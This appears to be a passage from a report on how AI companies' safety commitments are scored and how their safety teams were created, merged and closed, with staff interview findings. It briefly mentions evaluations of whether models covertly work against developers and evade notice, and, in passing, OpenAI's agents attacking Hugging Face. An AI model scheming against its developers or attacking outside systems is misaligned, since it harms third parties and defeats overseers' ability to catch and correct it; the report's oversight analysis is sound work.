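Promises that don't apply to a company cause a similar problem. Anthropic got full marks for watermarking AI-generated pictures and sound because it made no models that produce them. For the security of model weights, the paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The entire difference comes from giving Palantir full marks by default because it doesn't seem to develop frontier models.

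Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them. If each awarded points about as often as in the final scores, they would have agreed on about half by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.5. The whole group settled the disagreements by discussion. Another group could easily have settled some of them differently, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

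Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. They advise governments to ask for precise promises and for published proof that companies have kept them. The White House Accord of September 2026 follows this advice in part by providing for outside auditors, according to the Associated Press.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company from A+ (worth 4.3) to F (worth 0) in the domains they know about, weighing the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

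| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Existential safety | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | No |
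| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

Anthropic has led every edition since the first, in December 2024, when it got a C. Lower in the rankings, Meta rose from sixth to fourth between winter 2025 and summer 2026, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a fuller safety framework, while the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They also criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children.

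Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower grade in 2026 and only Meta got a higher one. But a letter grade can make a small change in score look large. OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C could reflect a drop of as little as 0.02, because it scored 2.28 and a C+ requires at least 2.3. The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ in 2026, but its table gives a C, which is consistent with how the table grades the other companies.

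Existential safety is the weakest domain by far. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that could match or exceed people, its monitoring of models used internally, its own research on extreme risks and its support for outside researchers. No company got more than a D+, and six got an F. Without this domain, Anthropic's overall grade would rise from the C range to a B-, with an average of about 2.9.

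The experts found that even the three leaders lacked an explicit strategy. Those companies scored above the rest because of their research and their help to outsiders. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, since finding a dangerous goal inside a model doesn't remove it. The low grades may partly reflect the state of the science. If nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, no company can publish a convincing plan to do it. In that case, the grades support the charge that companies are building something they can't yet control, but are weaker evidence of which company is trying hardest.

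The institute also sends companies a 35-question survey on matters they seldom publish, including their safety teams, whistleblowing policies and internal use of new models. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026. xAI did not, although it had answered before. Refusing counts against a company both because the experts see less evidence about it and because answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

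Another of those indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, organised that statement, so companies get credit for supporting one of its campaigns. The institute also published the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It chose the experts for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest, and leaves the grades to them, but some are campaigners too, such as Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation.

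An organisation that wants companies to stop is likely to think they all fall short. This is a reason to trust its ranking of the companies more than its grades, though the ranking may also favour companies whose leaders talk about extinction.

Changes in the 2026 edition make it harder to compare with the previous one. It kept 35 indicators and added two under current harms, on serious incidents and on military use. It also added Mistral to the companies graded and Robert Trager to the panel. A company that did nothing new between the editions could therefore lose marks, especially if it sells to armed forces. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the 2026 grades without these additions.

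### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found 12 published frameworks. Two of these came from Nvidia and the coding company Magic, which were not among the 16 original signatories, so at most ten of those 16 had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) still had none when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026.

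A company can publish a framework without committing to much, so Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored what each framework commits the company to do. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. In their view, a good framework includes thresholds and safeguards, states how much risk the company will accept, and says that the company will pause if it can't put the required safeguards in place.

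Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a framework would get if it matched the best company on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
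| Overall | 18% | 54% |

An average company could triple its score by copying its rivals' best practices. The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because other industries have long experience with it. Even so, seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its equivalent post, and no other company scored more than 25%.

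Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. On important decisions, including whether to pause development, most wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate".

Risk culture is one of six headings under governance, next to decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. The researchers score it like everything else, by looking for a commitment in the framework and quoting the words that support the score. They acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice and that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. This is a serious limit for culture, because a company can write that staff should speak up and then punish those who do.

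The AI Safety Index grades companies' treatment of whistleblowers as well as their written policies. The reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbade a former employee to criticise it. They also found gaps between policy and track record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. A high score for written policies should therefore count for little until employees' accounts support it.

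Anthropic also came top of the index for safety frameworks, with a B-. This is not fully independent confirmation, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although its own experts set the grades. The two scorecards also seem to disagree sharply about how good the best framework is. Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, a fail in most exams, when they measured it against what they would expect of a nuclear plant.

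### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be, and set the safeguards that each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models until the safeguards were ready. This promise did not depend on what other companies did.

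The second version, from October 2024, kept the idea but added an exception in a footnote. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then acknowledge how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and press the American government for regulation.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the exception far more important. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy instead relies heavily on plans for future safety work, which Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on published Risk Reports. The index's reviewers credited the policy for outside review of those reports and outside checks on whether Anthropic follows its procedures.

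Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Gan's model of the AI race gives this argument some support, since one company's restraint achieved much less in the model than a rule binding everyone.

Critics respond that a promise to stop matters most when keeping it would hurt the company. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's panel wants companies to make a firm promise to pause whatever their competitors do, because conditional promises encourage all of them to race to the bottom.

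Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would do little to reduce the danger, but the critics are right that the new text gives everyone else much less to rely on. Little of the original promise remains, because it now depends on Anthropic having a significant lead. Frontier companies often release comparable models within months of each other, so a company may seldom have such a lead, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it does.

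OpenAI made a similar change ten months earlier, in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Its condition is easier to check than Anthropic's because outsiders can see a rival's release, but not how far ahead Anthropic thinks it is. However, the index's reviewers complained that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group that advises them on safety.

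Under conditions like these, one company's carelessness can spread to the rest. Suppose five companies have each promised to be careful only while the others are, and each has an independent 10% chance in any year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. A single such release would free the other four from their promises. For any one company, the chance that at least one of its four rivals does this in a given year is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

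The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause. All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to pause and mention no exception for competitors. But the commitments let each company set its own limits, so signing them guaranteed little.

### What the scores leave out

A scorecard based on published documents can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that doesn't disclose what it does. A low security score, for example, may reflect caution, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. Scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues ignored press reports, so they could not mark OpenAI down for turning down its superalignment team's requests for chips, as Fortune reported. OpenAI scored highest in their study, which covered a period that included the team's end.

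None of the three scorecards includes the number of safety staff, which companies rarely publish. The institute's reviewers raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly just for having dedicated safety teams. A company that cut such a team from 40 people to five might therefore keep the same score.

Scorecards are also bad at comparing strict promises with weak ones. Suppose two companies each find that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The first had promised to pause in that case, but releases the model anyway. The second had promised only to consider pausing, considers it briefly, and releases its model too. The public faces the same danger from both models, but a scorecard of kept promises would give the second company full marks and the first none. A scorecard of written commitments, like the one by Stelling and colleagues, would rate the first higher.

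A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first, and its score on a long scorecard may hardly change. If all 65 criteria in the SaferAI evaluation counted equally, dropping a promise to pause would lower a company's score by 1.5 percentage points, and adding an internal auditor could raise it by the same amount. The real weights differ, but on any scorecard with dozens of criteria, a company can offset the loss of one major commitment with several small improvements.

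California's SB 53 may add to the temptation to write vague frameworks. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a company with a strict framework risks a fine that a company with a vague one can avoid. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that nobody is yet sure what counts as a violation. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after the law took effect, but the timing alone doesn't show that the law was the reason, and $1 million is a trivial sum for Anthropic.

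Scorecards would be more useful if they gave each company separate scores for how much its promises demand and how well it has kept them, and if they kept every old version of the text. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. They point out that, without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

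## Case histories of safety teams founded, merged and closed

A company that closed a safety team would lose few points on any of these scorecards, yet critics cite closures more often than scores. The significance of a closure depends on what the team did, how many people it had, whom it reported to, what it could stop, and where its people and duties went afterwards. OpenAI has the longest record of such changes, and Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI offer contrasts.

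### Superalignment, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its superalignment team. Fortune (2024) described the team's task as making sure that people could safely control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI gave them four years and its 20% computing pledge, but didn't announce the team's size.

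By the end of that year, OpenAI had divided its safety work by how soon the danger might arise. According to *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the safety systems team worked to prevent misuse of existing models, while superalignment was to develop safety standards for future superhuman models. The preparedness team covered the period in between and tested the newest models for catastrophic risks. Superalignment was therefore a research group and wasn't responsible for approving releases.

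The team's influence came mostly from its leaders. Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board and voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and three directors who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), including Sutskever, lost their seats (Fortune, 2024). The superalignment team kept its name for another six months, but neither of its leaders sat on the board during that time.

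Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The remaining members joined other research groups, and John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research. OpenAI said that spreading the work across its research would help it reach its safety goals. But Leike joined Anthropic that month, and Schulman followed in August, less than three months after taking over. Lilian Weng, who led safety systems, left in November.

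This closure does suggest weaker commitment. OpenAI lost the team's leaders and then their successor, and no other team took on the four-year goal as its main job. The researchers who stayed may have continued the same experiments, but the deadline had been set for the team, so outsiders could no longer hold them to it.

### AGI readiness and mission alignment, 2024 to 2026

The AGI readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, but it could not stop a release. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other departments, as the AI newsletter Obsolete reported.

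In this case, the team's head resigned before OpenAI closed the team. OpenAI didn't push out a team that wanted to stay together, but it chose not to appoint a new head. The team's economists went to work under OpenAI's new chief economist, where they could study jobs and growth much as before. It's less clear who took over the task of telling OpenAI's leaders that they weren't ready.

A month earlier, on 25 September 2024, Altman had announced that Joshua Achiam would lead another new team, for mission alignment, which was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation.

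Journalists disagreed about whether this had been a safety team. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, described its work as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". A version of the same story quoted by Ftrain says the team communicated the company's mission to the public and to employees. Data Phoenix says the team's work was mainly communication, but that it also checked whether OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with its mission.

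If the seven people on the mission alignment team were doing alignment research, OpenAI had cut a second research team in two years, but if they mostly explained the mission to colleagues, we can infer little from the closure about research on catastrophic risk. Mission alignment was more like AGI readiness than superalignment, which Gizmodo considered its predecessor. Mission alignment and AGI readiness both worked more on the company's conduct than on its models.

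OpenAI kept all seven people at first, which makes this the mildest of its closures. Five months later, Achiam told colleagues that he was leaving. Because "reassigned" only describes where people are on the day of a reorganisation, a fair count of who stayed would check again after a year.

### Safety merges with research, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, left the company. According to Stan, his work had covered model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain took over as interim head, reporting to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Stan counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

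Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo that Zeff obtained for Wired. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement, he added that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

If OpenAI acted on that statement, its safety staff gained the early influence that embedding is meant to give them. But Chen's memo also describes the pressure that worries critics, since faster releases leave less time for testing. Glaese is now responsible for both the research schedule and the safety work that might delay it. Her decisions when the two conflict would be better evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety than her title is.

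Wired reported the merger on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, so the merger wasn't a response to the attack.

It also took place during a wider shake-up. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Altman's deputy, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer had all left within about a month. One of its sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing of weak leaders. OpenAI replaced its sales chief in the same month as its safety chief, so it may have been reorganising the whole company. Even so, by mid-August it had lost four senior people with knowledge of its safety work: Heidecke; Achiam; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams.

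For comparison, OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020, rebuilt it in 2024 and broke it up again in November. Ryan reports that the company had by then concluded that its general-purpose models could handle robotics without a separate team. Few people would call either closure a moral failure, and they show that OpenAI also dissolves specialist teams for reasons unrelated to safety.

A safety team's reorganisation is weaker evidence of lost interest in safety at a company that reorganises often, such as OpenAI, than at one that rarely does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company losing interest in safety has a 60% chance of reorganising its safety team in a given year, and that a company with steady interest has a 30% chance because it reorganises all its teams often. Someone who thought lost and steady interest equally likely should put the chance of lost interest at 67% (0.6 /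 0.9) after hearing of a reorganisation. If the company with steady interest had only a 5% chance of reorganising the team, the figure would be 92% (0.6 / 0.65).

### The preparedness team, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI set up the preparedness team in late 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release. These risks included cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team was more closely involved in release decisions than OpenAI's other safety teams, because the company's frontier safety framework relied on its tests.

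The preparedness team never had a veto, however. It gave its results to a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which advised OpenAI's leaders. The leaders made the decisions, and a board committee oversaw them. Weakening the team would therefore weaken the evidence for those decisions without formally changing who could say no.

The team has had three heads.

| Head of preparedness | Period | Next role at OpenAI |
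|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | Research on AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Intern on a healthcare team |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Risks from AI that improves itself |

Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that Mądry moved to a different role within research. None of the safety staff left OpenAI when he gave up his safety post. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person with a safety role who had any power. If so, his move took away much of the safety staff's authority without reducing their number.

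When Candela moved on in April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was now "distributed across multiple teams". The company had put governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Agarwal chaired and whose leaders served one-year terms. This was sixteen months before the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the team up. Candela's post as head seems to have stayed empty for about ten months after he left the role, until OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling Scandinaro "by far the best candidate".

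OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk team at the end of July, the Financial Times reported in August 2026. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, as saying the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The company also described its wider cuts as streamlining before its planned share sale. Both reasons may be true, but only the first is about safety.

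OpenAI then denied that it had disbanded the team. It gave several outlets the same statement, which said that cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement each had their own research leader. These leaders all report to Jain. Engadget apologised for the first version of its article, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and wrote that, as far as it understood, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. But Constantin noted in an update that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

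Despite their conflicting headlines, neither side disputes that the work continues and that senior people in separate teams are responsible for biological and cyber risk. Scandinaro is staying at the company to concentrate on AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* (2026), an Italian report based on the Financial Times. That is one of the three areas in OpenAI's statement, so he may have gone from leading all three to leading one.

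The remaining disagreement is largely about the word "team". If three groups of specialists share a manager but belong to separate departments, OpenAI can call them a team and the Financial Times can say the team was disbanded. Whether anyone still has an overview of all three groups' work depends on Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems. OpenAI did not explain in its statement how she combines their results.

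Preparedness work therefore lost its separate leadership in the reorganisation, but is not known to have lost any staff. The change can fairly be seen as lowering the work's status, but the evidence does not show that the work ended. OpenAI had described much the same arrangement in April 2025, so the July 2026 change may have been a return to normal after six months with a dedicated head.

### Outside assessors, November 2026

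OpenAI's newest safety group is staffed by outside organisations. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Mowshowitz, gives the fullest account. Apollo will send six people for four months. Their tests will include whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice models doing this.

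The assessors can publish, but the terms Mowshowitz quotes give them no power to stop training or a release. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

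Critics had expected more because Altman had promised in September that assessors would have access similar to employees'. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that such work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

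Mowshowitz was pleased that the programme existed, since no law required it, but agreed that it fell short of the promise. The programme can still publish an unwelcome result under its own name, which an internal team can't easily do. But it is a poor substitute for a permanent team, because Apollo's six people leave after four months and the models keep changing.

### Google's Ethical AI team and Google DeepMind

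Google's best-known dispute was about AI's present harms. Google Research's Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, studied bias and other social effects of AI. In late 2020 managers asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She left that December. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had copied confidential documents out of the company.

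The dispute was more about the team's independence than its headcount, because Google's managers could stop the team from publishing a paper and the team had no power to stop a product release.

Google kept the team and moved it into a new centre with other groups working on responsible AI, led by Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering. In May 2021 she said at a Wall Street Journal event that Google would double its researchers in the field to 200 over the following years. The announcement came just after Google had removed the two researchers who had most often embarrassed it. Judged by staff numbers, Google's commitment would appear to be growing, but many of Gebru's former colleagues would have said it was shrinking.

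Three years later, Google DeepMind's safety work grew without a comparable dispute. In February 2024 the company combined its safety teams and some new researchers in an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, led by Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley. One part works on Gemini's safety and another on risks from AGI.

Rohin Shah and two colleagues gave figures for the second part in a forum post that August. Their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, so it had nearly doubled in about twenty months (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90). They run the team and have a reason to make it look attractive to recruits, but their figures cover the same team over time, which most outside estimates can't do.

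The post didn't show what the larger team could stop. Some of its members test Gemini for dangerous capabilities under the company's frontier safety framework, but more senior people decide whether to release a model. Google DeepMind clearly assigned more staff to safety in those two years, though it is unknown whether they also gained more influence over decisions.

### Meta's responsible AI team

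Meta set up its responsible AI team in 2019 to find problems in how it trained AI, such as unrepresentative data. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had split the team up. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to the group that runs Meta's AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said that Meta would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support this work across the company.

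The team was already much weakened before the reorganisation in November 2023. Business Insider had reported that layoffs earlier that year left it a "shell of a team", and that it had little autonomy even before them, because it had to negotiate each proposal at length with other departments. On that account, the company's commitment fell months before the reorganisation made headlines, so the cause also lies earlier than November.

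After Meta closed a team that dealt with bias and fairness, it made more written promises about catastrophic risk. It published its first frontier safety framework in February 2025, and its rank in the Future of Life Institute's index rose in 2026 after it published a fuller one. The closure and the new promises concern different harms, so neither offsets the other.

### Anthropic's founders and xAI's small team

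A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left around the end of 2020. Several senior colleagues joined them, including Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability research. Dario later denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and said it made more sense to pursue their own vision than to argue with someone else's.

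OpenAI lost a large part of its safety leadership without closing a team or announcing a change of policy. It then rebuilt that leadership. Leike joined in early 2021 to lead alignment research, and two and a half years later he was leading the superalignment team.

Because people move between the two companies, it also matters whose commitment is being assessed. When Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic in 2024, OpenAI had two fewer safety leaders, but the number in the field stayed the same. Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI in 2026 also left the field's total unchanged. Someone who cares about the total amount of safety research should worry less about these moves than someone who thinks OpenAI is the company most likely to build a dangerous model.

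Anthropic has added safety staff since 2021, although nobody outside the company knows how many. Senior leaders have kept authority over safety decisions. Under the version of its frontier safety framework that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became Responsible Scaling Officer the same month. Anthropic's safety teams advise leaders who say they share the teams' concerns, and this arrangement works well as long as the founders are sincere.

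xAI launched in July 2023 with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of the company's already small safety team had recently announced they were leaving. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has defended the lack of a large safety department by saying that safety is everyone's job there.

Musk's argument is an extreme version of the case for embedded staff, and it has the same weakness: safety work can easily go undone when it is everyone's job. His argument would be more convincing if xAI had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey or otherwise shown outsiders what its engineers do about safety.

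### From closed team to weaker commitment

For each reorganisation, the table separates what happened to the people from what happened to their authority and duties.

| Change | People | Authority and duties |
|---|---|---|
| Google removes Ethical AI's leaders, 2020–2021 | Both leaders left; Google planned to hire more researchers | New executive in charge; managers kept control of publication |
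| Meta splits responsible AI, 2023 | Layoffs came first; most of the rest moved | Work went to product and infrastructure groups |
| OpenAI closes superalignment, 2024 | Both leaders left, then their successor | No team inherited the four-year goal |
| OpenAI closes AGI readiness, 2024 | Head left; others moved | Advice divided between departments |
| OpenAI closes mission alignment, 2026 | All seven moved; the head left five months later | No known power to lose |
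| OpenAI merges safety with research, 2026 | Head of safety left | One executive over both; OpenAI promised an earlier say |
| OpenAI reorganises preparedness, 2026 | No known job losses | No separate head |

Of the three closures, superalignment's is the strongest evidence of weaker commitment, because OpenAI lost people, leadership and a goal with a deadline at the same time, and mission alignment's is the weakest, because the team was small and had no known power over releases. Preparedness is the hardest to judge because the evidence that its work became less coordinated is an organisation chart. Even a modest loss of coordination there could be serious, since OpenAI's tests for biological and cyber risks matter more to public safety than anything mission alignment did.

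A team can also keep its name while its members change. When OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included five technical staff: Mądry, Weng, Schulman, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki. Eleven months later, only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI, according to Obsolete. The committee had not closed, but it had lost three of its five original specialists.

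### Why closures dominate the record

Companies announce new safety teams and journalists report closures, but a team can double or halve in between without anyone outside hearing of it. Platformer broke the news that OpenAI had decided to move all seven people out of its mission alignment team, and other outlets soon repeated it. The 37% growth of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team appeared in one paragraph of a forum post. If that team had reached 30 people, the low estimate in the 2025 forum analysis, it would have added about eight, one more than mission alignment had in total.

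Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten safety teams have 20 members each. In one year, two teams close and all their members leave the field, while the other eight grow by 30%. The field loses 40 people and gains 48, so it ends the year with 208, up from 200. Someone who read only about the closures would think the field had shrunk by a fifth.

Public reports can also understate losses, because gradual departures get as little attention as gradual growth. OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff, by Kokotajlo's estimate, and this became public only because he told a reporter. Correcting for selection therefore means allowing for unreported losses as well as unreported growth.

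Reporting errors can inflate the count of closures. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its software-written entry dated 16 August, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (OECD, 2026), recorded as fact that OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team. OpenAI denied this within two days. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reflects the denial, but anyone who counted closures from the monitor's entry would have counted a disputed case as certain. Adnkronos called preparedness the third safety team to disappear in two years, just after listing three others.

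Job titles cause similar trouble. When David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026, Kommersant called him the head of its safety department. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* says he had led the safety systems team since 2024, but also lists Heidecke as the former head of safety systems. Robinson worked on the documents that OpenAI publishes about each model's safety, so he probably led one group within that department. A careless count of departures would therefore show OpenAI losing its head of safety twice in four months. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that the company also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn.

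Counting closures is also unfair to companies that create safety teams. OpenAI set up named teams, each with a leader, for superalignment, preparedness, AGI readiness and mission alignment, and drew bad publicity each time it changed one. xAI has far fewer safety staff and has drawn far fewer such headlines. If critics judged companies only by the teams they close, a company could best protect its reputation by never opening one.

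## What safety staff report: interviews, letters and resignations

People who have worked on a safety team know things an organisation chart can't show, such as whether managers acted on the team's warnings. Some have described their work to researchers anonymously, and others have spoken publicly, usually after leaving.

### Interviews with responsible AI staff

The most systematic evidence comes from two studies of staff who deal with bias, fairness and other present harms. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). They found many interviewees through the recommendations of others, and left out anyone who did only research because they wanted people whose work affected products. Fourteen of the 26 worked alone rather than in a team. Eleven volunteered for the work on top of their official jobs, so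 a count of job titles would have missed them.

Most interviewees said their employers acted only when bad publicity or the law forced them to. To win support, some therefore asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Employers mostly judged these staff on how much revenue their work brought in, which seldom reflects the harm they prevent. Some therefore argued that fixing a problem before launch costs less than fixing it afterwards.

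For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The interviewees found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle, but met resistance when a recommendation would delay a launch. One, whom the researchers call Sam, remembered teams saying "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when a major change would mean missing the deadline. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, which supports the case for embedding safety staff.

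Ethics workers also struggled to prove that their work was useful. Engineers asked them what fairness score to aim for, and often there was no clear answer. An intern called James worked on a team that had to show that a company would lose less money by slowing activity on its platform than by not slowing it, but he never saw anyone manage to show this.

James also had three bosses in three months. Ethics workers had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. A company can therefore set back its safety work by reorganising, even if every employee keeps a job.

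Speaking up carried personal risks. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem around a launch, and he would have had no protection if he reported it. Many interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of these risks, and cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

Ali and colleagues interpret these findings as decoupling, because leaders approved of the ethics teams but gave them little authority or money. They also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but the answers fit the interviews.

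When Rakova and colleagues held a workshop on their early results, several groups recommended a veto over AI systems, with nobody able to overrule it. None of OpenAI's safety teams is known to have had such a veto.

The two studies largely agree, but neither used a random sample. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Both studies took place before the boom that followed ChatGPT, or just as it began. Comparable interviews with staff who work on catastrophic risk are hard to find.

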